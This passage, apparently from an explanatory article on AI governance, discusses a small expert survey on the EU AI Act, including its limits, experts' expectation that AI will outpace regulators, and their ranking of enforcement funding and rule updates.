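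Ojanen and colleagues published the survey in December 2025 but collected these answers in April and May 2024, so the answers don't reflect the events of 2026. Each question had only 21 or 22 respondents, and the 28% represents six people. Only two people on the panel came from industry. The survey shows what a group of well-informed Europeans wanted and expected at the time, but it is no basis for calculating the odds of a treaty.

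More than 80% of the same experts expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. In a second round, the researchers asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changed. The experts ranked money and staff for enforcement first, with 84% rating them important, and updates to the detailed rules second. A definition of AI broad enough to cover future technology ranked lower, at 61%. If they are right, even a narrow rule needs a well-funded body to enforce and update it. In the invented example, keeping the rule up to date moved the break-even point from 8 years to 21, more than any other change.
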